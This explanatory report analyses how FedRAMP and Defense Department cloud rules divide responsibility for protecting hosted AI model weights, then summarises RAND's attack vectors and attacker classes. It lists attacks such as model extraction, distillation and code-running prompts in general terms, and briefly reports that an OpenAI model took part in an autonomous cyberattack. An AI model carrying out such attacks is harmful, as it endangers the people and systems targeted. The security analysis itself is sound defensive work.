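The mission owner has to keep control of the keys that encrypt its stored data. It can run a key server inside the Department's own network or rent a dedicated key device that only it manages. It can also use the provider's key management service if the National Security Agency (NSA) has evaluated it, an evaluation that takes at least three months. If only the mission owner holds the keys, a provider's employee who copies the storage gets unreadable files. The mission owner can also destroy data without the provider's help by deleting the keys.

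This protection ends when the system decrypts the data to use it, because the data is then readable in memory. DISA tells mission owners who delete keys after a leak of classified data to clear those unencrypted copies separately. Providers of finished applications may have no way to let customers hold the keys. In that case, the mission owner must analyse the risk with the data's owners before moving any data, and its authorizing official must accept that nobody may be able to prove the data is gone when the contract ends.

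For monitoring, the mission owner must also designate a cybersecurity service provider, usually a defence organisation that US Cyber Command has authorized, and agree with it early in the design on which logs the cloud will supply. The contract must state who performs each monitoring task. This helps prevent a vendor from collecting logs that no one reads, provided the mission owner names someone for each task. The cloud provider must send an initial report, even an incomplete one, within one hour of establishing that an incident is reportable or very likely to be.

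### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The January 2025 provider guide gave existing IL5 and IL6 services until the end of 2025 to meet the fifth revision of the NIST catalogue and, if they had not already done so, to move to the High baseline. Each provider had 30 days to submit a plan. During the transition, mission owners could be using services not yet assessed against the new controls, and DISA left them and their authorizing officials to decide whether to accept that risk. The heading of the mission owner guide's list of thirteen contract controls still refers to the fourth revision.

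In September 2025, the Department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, a five-phase process intended to replace the Risk Management Framework and rely more on automation and continuous monitoring. DISA's January 2025 guides predate it and instruct mission owners to follow the older framework.

They also predate FedRAMP's 2026 rules, which matters because IL6 is built on the FedRAMP baseline. For example, PS-4 governs how quickly an organisation must cut off a departing employee's access. The provider guide lets a cloud host use FedRAMP's deadline, while the mission owner guide requires the Department's. If the PS-4 deadline is among the values FedRAMP has since dropped, a provider could read the provider guide as permission to set its own, and a mission owner that wants the Department's deadline would need to put it in the contract.

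## Who is responsible for the weights when a model runs in an authorized cloud?

FedRAMP and DISA both divide security duties between a provider and its customers. The developer of a hosted AI model may be neither. It stands to lose the most if someone steals the weights, but another company may store and run the copy the government uses. Who must protect that copy depends on how the agency gets the model.

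Agencies were using three hosting arrangements in late 2026. In a host-served arrangement, the cloud host runs the model as its own managed service. In a developer-run arrangement, the developer holds its own authorization and offers the model from servers it rents from a cloud host. In a self-hosted arrangement, an agency or application vendor runs a copy of the weights in its own cloud account or on government premises.

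### Host-served models

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from many developers through Amazon Bedrock, a managed service. AWS runs Bedrock under a FedRAMP High authorization in GovCloud, its separate regions for US government customers.

AWS's *Data protection* states that the Bedrock team owns and operates one "Model Deployment Account" for each developer in each region that offers Bedrock. After a developer delivers a model, AWS makes a complete copy in that account. The developer has no access to the account, to Bedrock's logs, or to customers' prompts and the model's answers. AWS refers to copying the developer's "inference and training software" and does not mention weights, but Bedrock could not answer requests without them. Because the accounts are regional, offering a model in another region creates another copy to protect.

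AWS used to describe a different layout, in which each developer uploaded its models to an escrow account and Bedrock called them from there. An answer on the AWS community forum, under the question *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, quotes this older documentation. In the current description, the developer has no role after delivering its model.

The authorization boundary in this arrangement belongs to AWS and excludes the developer. The software that serves the model reads the weights, and any AWS employee with permission to access the storage or the machines can read them too. The agency receives only the model's answers. AWS is accountable for the controls, the agency accepts the remaining risk, and the developer does not have to sign anything in the authorization process.

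### Developer-run models

OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which lets other software send requests to OpenAI's models, had reached FedRAMP Moderate through the 20x route. *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* says that OpenAI owns and manages the ChatGPT version for the customer, and that this version has tighter access restrictions than the standard edition. Because 20x is open only to services on certified infrastructure, the weights are presumably on rented servers, though the announcement does not name the cloud. In late 2026, the service's FedRAMP listing showed one agency authorization.

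OpenAI has no FedRAMP High certification of its own. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* shows audits of its government products against FedRAMP Low, FedRAMP Moderate and a Texas state program, and has no column for High.

The certification applies to the service, so the weight files inside its boundary can change with each new model. In April, OpenAI was offering agencies GPT-5.5. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that the GPT-5.6 models had become available, weeks after one of them took part in an autonomous cyberattack.

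xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is applying for High. FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization* reported in April 2026 that the Department of Agriculture was sponsoring the application, and cited an accounting firm's estimate that the process could take a couple of years. A Class D listing on the FedRAMP Marketplace, probably xAI's, has been in process since 10 April 2026 and had no agency authorizations in November. Agencies did not have to wait to buy the product. GSA (2025) had already offered Grok to them for 42 cents per agency over 18 months, with the option to move later to subscriptions aligned with FedRAMP and the Defense Department's impact levels.

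In this arrangement, the developer is the provider, and its authorization boundary includes the storage and software that hold the weights. The cloud host has a separate boundary for its data centres and hardware. The developer's engineers can read the weights if they have access to the live systems. How much the host's staff could read depends on how the developer encrypts its storage and who holds the keys. The developer accounts for the controls, some of which it inherits from the host, and the agency still accepts the risk.

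Google trained Gemini and owns the cloud that hosts it, so no outside developer depends on another company to protect the weights. FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* listing shows two agency authorizations for the Class B service.

An accreditation level does not show which arrangement applies. GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's portal for commercial AI tools, added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government on 31 August 2026. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reported that both are accredited at IL5. It did not report who stores either model's weights, so a mission owner would have to ask.

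### Self-hosted models

Legion Intelligence sells software for running AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. In January, the company announced a FedRAMP High authorization for its cloud service and said it also supports workloads from IL2 to IL6 "on government premises" (Legion Intelligence, 2026). It did not say whose weights its product runs. Any weights it installs at a government site would be on machines the government controls, outside the FedRAMP-authorized cloud service. The agency or military service that owns those machines would have to authorize the local system itself.

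Poolside, which develops models that write software, documents a similar arrangement for customers in general. According to its *Bedrock privacy*, new installations can run models on local processors or call a model through an outside service. When a customer chooses local processors, Poolside gives them a working copy of the weights.

An agency can host an AI application without hosting the model's weights. Agencies install ChatGPT Gov in their own Microsoft Azure accounts, but OpenAI describes it as a front end, the part that users see. The weights stay with whoever serves the model behind it, so an agency that controls the application and its login system may still have no control over the copy of the weights used to answer its requests.

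An application vendor can also put another company between itself and the cloud host. Knox Systems runs a FedRAMP High environment inside AWS GovCloud where other vendors install their products. ExecutiveBiz's *Knox Secures FedRAMP High Status for AI-Managed Cloud Platform* reports that the environment has 52 controls beyond the High baseline. Vannevar, which makes software for homeland security and law enforcement, reached FedRAMP High through it in June 2026, according to Knox Systems (2026). If a vendor like Vannevar ran its own weights there, the vendor, Knox and AWS would share responsibility for protecting them.

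The table summarizes the three arrangements.

| | Host-served | Developer-run | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Models on Amazon Bedrock | ChatGPT Enterprise for FedRAMP | Products that run weights on the customer's own processors, as Poolside's can |
| Whose boundary contains the weights | The cloud host's | The developer's, on top of the host's | The vendor's or the agency's |
| Who can read the weights | The host's authorized staff | The developer's authorized staff, and possibly the host's | The vendor's or agency's administrators, and possibly the host's |
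| Who accounts for the controls | The host | The developer, with some inherited from the host | The vendor or agency, with some inherited from any cloud host |
| Who accepts the risk | The agency | The agency | The agency |

### A matrix for one weight file

No official matrix assigns responsibility for protecting a weight file, so the matrix below is an original one based on what each control requires. It covers the copy of a model that serves an agency at FedRAMP High, not the developer's original. In the last column, an application vendor runs the model in its own account at an authorized cloud. If the agency ran the model on its own premises, it would take on the duties of both vendor and host.

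| Control | Host-served | Developer-run | Self-hosted by a vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-6 (supplier assessments and reviews) | Host reviews the developer | Developer reviews the host | Vendor reviews the developer and the host |
| SI-7(15) (code authentication) | Host verifies; developer should sign the file | Developer signs and verifies | Vendor verifies; developer should sign the file |
| CM-7(5) (authorized software only) | Host | Developer | Vendor |
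| PE-3 (physical access control) | Host | Host | Host |
| SC-28 (protection of information at rest) | Host | Developer, with the host's encryption | Vendor, with the host's encryption |
| AC-3(2) (dual authorization) | No one; host if a contract adds it | No one; developer if a contract adds it | No one; vendor if a contract adds it |
| AU-6 (audit record review) | Host | Developer; host for its own staff | Vendor; host for its own staff |
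| SC-7(10) (prevention of exfiltration) | Host | Developer | Vendor |
| MP-6 (media sanitization) | Host | Host wipes disks; developer deletes its copies | Host wipes disks; vendor deletes its copies |
| IR-6 (incident reporting) | Host | Developer; host for its own service | Vendor; host for its own service |

SR-6 requires an organisation to review the risks that its suppliers bring. In a host-served arrangement, the developer is the supplier, so the host reviews the developer. The developer needs to know whether the host can keep the weights safe, but SR-6 does not provide for that review. In a developer-run arrangement, the developer is the host's customer and has to review the host as its supplier, so SR-6 covers the review the developer needs.

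SI-7(15) is the hardest control to assign. It requires a system to check cryptographically that software or firmware is authentic before installing it. A provider could argue that the control does not cover a weight file because the file is mostly numbers. But AWS describes a delivered model as "software," which supports the opposite reading. Even if SI-7(15) does not apply, its parent control, SI-7, covers the integrity of information as well as software.

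The company that installs the file has to check its signature. If the host signs the file after receiving it, a later check can detect changes made since then, but not tampering on the way from the developer. If the developer signs the file before sending it, the check can detect both. No FedRAMP rule requires a developer outside the authorization boundary to sign anything, which is why the matrix uses "should".

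CM-7(5) allows only approved programs to run. This matters for the weights because any program on the same machines might read them. The company that manages the machines keeps the list of approved programs. An agent may write and run new code as part of its work, so a vendor that sells agents would have to keep that code away from the machines that hold the weights, or the list would protect little.

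PE-3 is the only row with the same answer in all three columns, because the host controls the data centre in each case. The developer and the vendor must still secure the offices from which their engineers manage the service.

Whoever chooses the encryption settings and controls the keys is responsible for protecting the stored weights under SC-28. In a host-served arrangement, that is the host alone. SA-9(6), the Defense Department's rule on customer-held keys, does not change this because it covers only data that the customer places with the provider, and the agency did not place the weights there. In the other two arrangements, the developer or vendor is a customer of the host and can hold the keys.

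MP-6 requires an organisation to erase storage media before reusing or discarding them. Only the host can wipe or shred a physical disk. A developer or vendor that rents the storage can delete its encryption keys instead, but it also has to find every copy, including backups and files cached on the servers. When the host serves the model, the baseline makes the host responsible for used disks. It sets no date for removing the weights when the host stops offering the model, so the developer would need to agree a date with the host.

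**Access and copying.** AC-3(2) is the only one of the ten controls missing from the FedRAMP High list, so a High service doesn't have to implement it unless a contract requires it. If a contract required two people to approve an export of the weight file, both would work for the company that administers the storage. On Bedrock, a developer could not make one of its own employees the second approver, because AWS says developers cannot enter the accounts.

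AU-6 covers the review of logs. For weights, the relevant logs show who opened the file and from where, and on Bedrock only AWS can see them. An agency reviewing its own users' activity under the same control uses different logs, which record its requests to the model. In a self-hosted arrangement, the vendor has to review the logs for the weights unless it has agreed to split the work with the agency, and the misunderstanding about permit logs could easily recur.

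SC-7(10) requires an organisation to prevent information from leaving the system without permission and to test whether information could get out. A model provider cannot meet this requirement by closing the network, because the service has to send out answers constantly. The company that controls the outgoing connections therefore has to distinguish ordinary answers from a weight file leaving in pieces. On Bedrock, AWS would normally choose how often to run the exfiltration tests.

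SC-7(10) and SI-7(15) are in the High baseline but not the Moderate one, so the developer-run column describes what xAI would have to account for in a High package, not what FedRAMP currently requires of OpenAI. OpenAI also reported on the 20x indicators rather than the Rev5 controls. It may well prevent exfiltration and sign its weight files, but an agency would have to check OpenAI's own evidence for that.

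If an intruder copies the weights of a host-served model and touches nothing else, the host could conclude that it doesn't have to report the theft to FedRAMP or the agency. FedRAMP's reporting rules count only effects on federal customer data, and the host may not regard the weights as such data. Even a full report would go to FedRAMP and the agency, not to the developer.

IR-6(3), an enhancement in the Moderate and High baselines, might help the developer learn of a theft. It requires an organisation to give incident information to the provider of a product or service involved in the incident, and to others in the supply chain. On a reasonable reading, a host that treats the model as a supplier's product would have to tell the developer about the theft. This applies only if the host first classifies the theft as an incident, and the control sets no deadline.

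### Does the standard matrix leave out the developer?

None of the seven control-origin checkboxes in FedRAMP's High template mentions a developer. The common complaint that the official paperwork has columns for the provider and the customer, but none for a developer whose model someone else hosts, is therefore true of the checkboxes. "Shared" means shared with the customer, so a host cannot tick it to show that the developer supplies a signature and the host checks it.

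"Inherited" does not fit either, because many developers have no FedRAMP authorization for a host to inherit from. OpenAI has one, but a cloud host that runs OpenAI's weights on its own machines is not using OpenAI's authorized service, so OpenAI's protections for its own environment do not cover the host's copy. The form also requires a "responsible role" for each control, defined as an employee of the provider.

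Several controls in the High baseline do concern developers, including SA-10 (developer configuration management), SA-11 (developer testing and evaluation) and SA-21 (developer screening). NIST uses "developer" for anyone who builds a system or one of its parts, so a host could describe the model's developer under these controls. SR-6 covers the developer as a supplier. Under each of these controls, the host explains how it manages the risk from the developer, but none gives the developer a say in how the host protects the weights.

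The complaint applies when the company that owns the weights does not run them. When the developer runs the model, it is the provider in its own responsibility matrix and a customer in the host's. A vendor that hosts the model itself is also the provider for its own service, but the developer that supplied the weights is missing from the matrix.

FedRAMP has a good reason for the two columns, which tell an agency which company to hold responsible. From the agency's point of view, AWS should answer for everything that happens inside Bedrock. Some proposals would add a third column for the developer, but this would do little for an agency that wants to protect its prompts. The paperwork lists no owner for the weights because it exists for the agency, and the weights belong to the developer.

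The security decision record will not settle who is responsible for the weights, because a host's entry for a control could mention the developer's part but would not have to.

### What a developer can see of a hosted model

A developer that delivers a model to Bedrock keeps its original weights and knows which version it sent. Based on AWS's description, the developer cannot see the deployment account, the logs or the traffic. It therefore cannot check for itself who has opened the delivered copy, whether the encryption settings have changed, or whether the machines are sending out more data than the service should. Without the logs, it also has a harder time noticing when customers misuse the model.

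The separation protects customers, because a developer with no access to an agency's prompts cannot read them, leak them or hand them over. It also removes one route to the weights. An attacker who breaks into the developer cannot use the developer's access to reach the copy at AWS, but could still steal the developer's own copy.

The separation is not absolute. The European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" policy for data security, with exceptions that depend on the model. AWS may also store or review inputs and outputs in limited circumstances. In 2026, Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* criticised AWS for releasing new models with data retention and without warning. The security research firm said that one account-wide setting opted a customer in, and that AWS then treated that choice as the customer's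 responsibility. The post also questioned whether Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, would withstand government pressure to hand over customers' data. This concern assumes that Anthropic can obtain some of that data.

Those exceptions concern prompts and answers. They might help a developer spot misuse but would not reveal whether somebody had copied the weights. An agency that uses Bedrock in GovCloud should also check which retention terms apply to each model, because the terms can differ between regions.

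A self-hosted arrangement leaves the developer with even less control, because the whole installation belongs to someone else. A vendor may send usage reports, but none leave a closed network automatically. The developer also cannot switch the copy off remotely if the network has no outside connection. In a developer-run arrangement, the developer sees all of its own logs but few of the host's, as is normal for a cloud customer.

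### Do contracts fill the gap?

A cloud company might answer that responsibility for the weights belongs in a contract rather than in the matrix. The developer will not hand over such a valuable asset without a contract, and the host has a strong commercial reason to protect it, because a theft could drive other developers off its platform. Contracts can also go further than a federal baseline. A developer could require two people to approve any export of the file, a dedicated encryption key, inspection by an auditor of its choice, and a call within hours of a suspected theft. The federal rules offer some support for this approach, since the baseline control SR-8 requires providers to have agreements with companies in their supply chain about reporting compromises.

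Hosts and developers have incentives to protect the weights by contract, and contracts probably provide much of the protection today. They are least useful for agencies, because an agency is not a party to the agreement between host and developer and usually cannot read it. Its authorizing official therefore has to accept the risk without knowing what the host has promised. The FedRAMP assessor tests the host against the baseline and its security package, not the contract, so the host can pass even if it never sets up dual authorization that the contract requires.

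Contracts also mostly provide remedies after a breach. A developer can claim damages, but the money does not recover the weights, and misuse of a stolen model may harm people who were not party to the contract. An audit right can help earlier, but it does little unless the developer uses it and has staff or auditors who understand the host's systems. Smaller developers may lack both the staff to conduct audits and the bargaining power to get an audit clause.

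At IL6, citizenship and clearance rules may keep even a well-staffed developer from using an audit right. A developer without suitably cleared employees could not send anyone to inspect its weights there, and would have to rely on what the host was allowed to tell it.

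## Do the rules count model weights as something to protect?

Much of the protection for model weights comes from contracts because FedRAMP and the Defense Department wrote their rules to protect government information, and a commercial model's weights are usually not government information. The rules do cover weights as part of a service that handles government data. For example, a provider has to keep outsiders from tampering with them because altered weights could produce false answers for an agency. The rules rarely require anyone to keep the weights secret for their own sake, although many of the same controls make them harder to steal.

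### Rating by harm to the agency

An agency rates a system by the types of information in it. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199) defines a type as a specific category, such as medical, financial or proprietary information. For each type, NIST counts only harm to the organisation or to individuals, so a supplier's losses affect the rating only if they also hurt the agency or individuals.

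To help agencies with the rating, NIST Special Publication 800-60 lists federal information types and recommends a provisional level for each. The current list dates from 2008, and NIST began revising it with a draft, *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024). The draft takes its types from a model of the government's lines of business and from the official registry of controlled unclassified information. Both sources describe the work agencies do and the records it produces, so a supplier's trained model does not obviously fit. An agency may define its own type, but it has little reason to define one for a file it never sees.

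The rating therefore depends on what the agency does with the model. In the invented examples below, three agencies use identical weights.

| Use of the model | Worst harm from a failure involving the agency's data | System rating |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting text for a public website | An embarrassing error or a short delay | Low |
| Summarising benefit claims that include medical details | Serious harm to claimants' privacy or finances | Moderate |
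| Advising ambulance dispatchers | Deaths | High |

Ratings under FIPS 199 also don't depend on how much an attacker wants the information. A foreign intelligence service might spend years trying to steal frontier weights and ignore the website text beside them, but that difference would not affect their ratings.

At IL6, CNSSI 1253 applies instead of FIPS 199, which does not cover classified information or national security systems. The system rates high for confidentiality because of the Secret data it holds, and the weights again have no effect on the result.

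### Government data, software or a supplier's property?

DFARS's *Cloud Computing Services* (2023), a standard clause from the Defense Department's contracting rules, defines "Government data" as any material that the government creates or obtains in the course of official business. A government program that sends prompts to a hosted model obtains answers, not weights, so the weights fall outside this definition. If the developer delivers a copy for the program to run on its own servers, the weights seem to fit, because the program has then obtained machine-readable material for official business. The definition doesn't mention ownership, so the weights could fit even if the developer still owns them.

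The clause also covers "Government-related data", which is material that a contractor creates or obtains by storing, processing or communicating Government data. A model that existed before the contract does not qualify, but weights that a contractor fine-tunes (trains further) on Government data probably do. The clause excludes software coding and algorithms "not uniquely applied to the Government data", though a version tuned for one defence program would have trouble meeting that exclusion. A contractor may use Government-related data only to manage the environment that supports the Government data, unless the contracting officer approves another use in writing. On this reading, a developer could not use the tuned weights in its commercial product without that approval.

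It is less clear whether weights are software. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines a computer program as a set of instructions that makes a computer perform an operation, and a computer database as a collection of recorded data, which is not software. A weight file looks like a database because it contains numbers and no instructions. But the definition of software also includes algorithms and formulae, and weights are in effect the constants in a very long formula. These definitions come from a clause on the government's rights to use software, so they would not settle whether a security control such as SI-7(15) applies.

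Controlled unclassified information is a closer fit when an agency receives weights in confidence. Executive Order 13556, published as the White House's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010), established the program for protecting such information and listed proprietary business interests among its examples. The agency could therefore have grounds to mark and protect the weights as controlled information. This doesn't apply to an agency that only sends prompts, because it has no weights to mark.

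When a host serves the model, the weights are best described as a supplier's property. FedRAMP already treats some material it receives from providers this way. According to its *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026), a provider's certification data usually remains the provider's intellectual property and "is not federal information". The case for calling weights federal information is even weaker, because FedRAMP never receives them.

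### What falls within FedRAMP's scope

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires providers to include in the assessment everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. FedRAMP defines this data as material that an agency or its users supply to the service and that agency customers own. A developer's weights meet neither condition, so they are not federal customer data.

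The running copy of the weights is still in scope because every prompt passes through it. Its inclusion depends on how it affects the agency's data, so the reason to protect it varies with the kind of attack.

| What an attacker does to the weights | Effect on federal customer data | Does the scope rule give a reason to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alters them | The model may give wrong answers or follow hidden instructions | Yes |
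| Deletes them | The agency cannot use the service until the host restores them | Yes |
| Copies them | None directly | Usually not |

Copying the weights does matter under FedRAMP if the host has fine-tuned the model on an agency's records. Models can repeat passages from their training data, so a thief might recover some of those records from the weights. An indirect argument applies to any model. A thief with the weights can search in private for inputs that make the model misbehave, then use them against the copy that serves the agency. A host could reasonably agree or disagree that this makes harm to federal data "likely", which FedRAMP defines as "a reasonable degree of probability based on context".

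The provider decides what its scope includes. Schellman, an assessment firm, reads the 2026 rules to mean that a provider need only include resources that touch or could affect federal customer data in its boundary. The change follows from FedRAMP's *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard*, which proposed excluding other resources from assessment. This saves providers a lot of unnecessary work. But a host could also keep a second copy of the weights for performance testing, on machines that never process a federal prompt, and leave those machines out of the boundary, even though that copy would be as useful to a thief as the one inside.

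A host may add a supplement to its package describing how it protects such copies, but FedRAMP does not certify what the supplement covers. FedRAMP also notes that an agency's contract can require a provider to protect additional data. But FedRAMP limits agencies' power to add security requirements, so an agency that wanted extra protection for weights would probably have to show why it needs a supplier's property kept secret.

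Some copies of model weights used by agencies fall outside FedRAMP. FedRAMP excludes vendor software that an agency installs in its own cloud account, though the underlying cloud stays in scope. If an agency installed model weights this way, the cloud provider's assessor would examine the data centre and the storage service, while the agency's own authorization would have to cover who can open the weights file.

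The DFARS clause in defence contracts requires a contractor to report all cyber incidents related to the cloud service, including those that compromise any information on the system. A host would therefore have to report stolen weights to the Defense Department even if FedRAMP's rules did not require a report. The contractor must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. However, the clause defines a cyber incident as actions taken "through the use of computer networks", so it may not cover an employee who walks out with a disk. It also does not require the contractor to tell the developer.

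### Can the government classify a developer's weights?

Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must belong to a listed category, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage its disclosure would do to national security.

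Frontier weights could meet the last two conditions. The listed categories include technological matters relating to national security, and officials could cite the harm a hostile government might do with a stolen model. The obstacle is the condition on ownership and control, because a company that trains a commercial model with its own money does not produce it for the government.

The government could argue that it controls the copy on its own servers, and the order does not define control. But the developer still holds an identical file and sells access to it, so it is hard to see how the government controls the information itself. The order also forbids officials to classify information to restrain competition, or when they have significant doubt about the need to classify it. A contractor that believes it has originated information requiring classification must protect it and send it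 to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide under the same four conditions.

The order leaves nuclear weapons information to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines "Restricted Data" by subject, not by ownership. Weights that could reproduce nuclear weapon designs might therefore raise a question under that Act even if the model were entirely private.

Moving a commercial model into an IL6 enclave does not make it classified, because location is not one of the order's conditions for classification. The enclave still protects the model file with the same barriers and cleared staff that protect the Secret data around it.

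Fine-tuning on Secret data changes the status of the weights. Under the order, anyone who incorporates classified information in new material, or generates it "in new form", must carry over the original markings. This is called derivative classification, and it needs no new decision by a classifying official. Nobody can read a report directly from the billions of numbers that training adjusts. But if the tuned model can answer questions with facts from Secret reports, its weights contain those facts in some form, and the safe course is to mark the whole file Secret. The ownership condition is not an obstacle here, because the source information is already classified.

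This question may soon have practical consequences. In March 2026, beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quoted an MIT Technology Review report that the Department was discussing secure environments where AI companies would train military versions of their models. Until then, models in classified settings had used Secret documents to answer questions but had not been trained on them. The report warned that such training could embed surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in the models. According to The Decoder, the Department planned to try unclassified data first and would keep ownership of the data. Owning the data does not settle who would own the tuned weights, but the weights would be classified whoever owned them.

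Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a small separate file called an adapter. An agency that tuned a model this way could arguably mark only the adapter as Secret. For documents, the order similarly asks officials to put a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum where practicable. If the training instead changed the original weights, the developer could not take the resulting file back to its unclassified systems.

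Unclassified training data can cause the same problem. The order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. A model tuned on thousands of unclassified maintenance records might, for example, reveal which aircraft are unfit to fly. An official would have to make the classification decision, because there would be no classified source to take the marking from.

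### Do ordinary controls protect the weights anyway?

These categories arguably make little difference to how hard the weights are to steal. The locks under PE-3 protect every disk in the building, and the access rules under AC-3 apply to every file in the system. The host also screens its staff and reviews its logs for the whole service. If the weights are inside the FedRAMP High boundary, they get these protections even if nobody has thought about their value.

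The rating rules also give this view some support. RA-2, the security categorization control, requires an organisation to categorize the system and the information it "processes, stores, and transmits" (as reproduced in ATO Pathways' *RA-2*). A system that runs a model stores its weights, and NIST's definition of confidentiality includes protecting proprietary information, so an agency that runs its own copy could rate the weights as a separate type of information. It could even count the harm that a stolen model might do to individuals and arrive at a high rating.

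This objection is mostly right about physical protection and access to the running copy. It is weaker on encryption, because SC-28 lets the organisation specify which stored information the control protects. A host could enter "federal customer data" and meet the control without encrypting its weights.

Controls that depend on judgement raise a similar problem. A team that applies SC-7(10), the exfiltration control, with agency records in mind might set its alarms to detect personal data or document markings. Those alarms would miss a weight file leaving in encrypted pieces, and the assessor might not object, since the agency's data would be safe. A careful host can still protect its weights well, but the assessor has to check that protection only as far as it affects the agency's data.

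### The weakest copy

Even excellent protection inside one boundary does not protect copies of the weights elsewhere. A developer might sell the same model through a commercial cloud, a FedRAMP High region and an IL6 region. Classified use is growing. Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026) reported agreements covering classified systems in May, and Setty's *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (2026) named Nvidia, Google and SpaceX among the companies. Agencies can also use a commercial service directly, since FedRAMP excludes public chatbots from its scope when employees enter only public or non-sensitive information.

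If the three regions run identical weights, a thief needs only one copy and can choose the easiest. Suppose that pᵢ is the chance that someone steals copy i within a year, and that thefts of different copies are independent. The chance that every copy stays safe is the product of the separate chances, so the chance of at least one theft is:

P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The theft probabilities below are invented for illustration, since nobody has published reliable rates for any of these environments. If the chance of theft is 5% for the commercial copy, 2% for the FedRAMP High copy and 0.5% for the IL6 copy, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 1 − (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.995), or about 7.4%.

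| Case | Commercial | FedRAMP High | IL6 | At least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 5% | 2% | 0.5% | 7.4% |
| Nobody can steal the IL6 copy | 5% | 2% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Nobody can steal either government copy | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| The developer halves the commercial risk | 2.5% | 2% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

In this example, halving the risk to the commercial copy reduces the overall risk slightly more than making both government copies impossible to steal. The overall risk cannot fall below the risk to the weakest copy, however strict the rules are for the others. Even a well-protected new copy adds some risk, which is one reason RAND, a research organisation, advises developers to limit the number of copies.

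The independence assumption is questionable because an IL6 service closely copies the provider's commercial cloud, so one software flaw could expose both. If copies tend to fail together, the chance of at least one theft falls below 7.4%, though not below 5%. But a flaw found in the commercial cloud could then also help an attacker who wants the Secret data. Adding more copies, such as the developer's own or those in other commercial regions, would raise the chance of at least one theft.

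The argument applies only to copying, and only when the weights are identical. Tampering with the commercial copy does not change the one in the IL6 enclave, so each region's integrity controls protect its own users. A military version fine-tuned on Secret data should exist only in classified environments, so its secrecy depends on the protection there, and breaking into the commercial cloud would not give a thief an equivalent model.

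## What protection has been proposed for frontier weights?

A developer that wants to protect every copy of its weights needs a standard that doesn't depend on whose data is stored beside them. Most current proposals start from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which defines each level of protection by the attacker it should stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies. It considered only theft of the weights, not attacks such as poisoning training data. It also excluded models that a developer has already published, because guarding one copy of public weights achieves nothing.

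### The 38 attack vectors

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, meaning ways to get at the weights, in nine categories.

| Category | Attack vectors |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Flaws that already have a fix; known flaws without a full fix; single zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about); a large supply of zero-days |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking staff; cracking passwords; finding exposed logins; extending access already gained |
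| Undermining the access control system | Weak encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors; coding flaws; secrets that break a security protocol |
| Bypassing the main security system | Wrong settings; less secure copies of the data; less secure ways to log in |
| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in machine learning software; sabotage of that software's supply chain; prompts that make a system run code; model extraction; model distillation |
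| Unusual access to data or networks | Reaching networks with no outside connection; side channels, such as a computer's radio emissions; wiretaps |
| Physical access | Direct access to machines; planted devices; access to devices elsewhere; evading entry controls; breaking into protected hardware; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply chain | Services and equipment; outside code; vendors with access to information |
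| Human intelligence | Bribes and cooperation; extortion; placing a spy as a job candidate; pressure on the organisation; access that the organisation itself approves |

RAND found real cases of most of these and included a few others because several experts vouched for them. A strong defence against one category does little against another, so a bribed engineer can still steal the weights of a developer that patches its software promptly.

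Model extraction and distillation work through the same interface that paying customers use, so guards at the data centre do nothing to prevent them. In extraction, an attacker works out some or all of the weights from the model's answers. In distillation, the attacker trains a second model to imitate those answers.

The supply chain category includes the cloud host. RAND's examples of attacks through outside services include a 2023 case in which Chinese spies exploited a flaw in Microsoft's cloud.

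### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five classes by operational capacity (OC), a rough measure of the people, time, money and existing infrastructure behind one operation. Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it.

| Class | Resources for one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
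| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone; skilled groups pursuing minor targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Major criminal groups and industrial spies; also disgruntled employees, who have fewer resources but already have access |
| OC4 | About 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
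| OC5 | About 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The class of attack a developer faces therefore depends on how badly a government wants the developer's model.

### Which attackers could carry out which attacks

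RAND scored the feasibility of each attack vector for each class of attacker from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score estimates the chance that one operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic defences. An operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take further steps. The scores reflect a rough consensus among the experts, not measured success rates.

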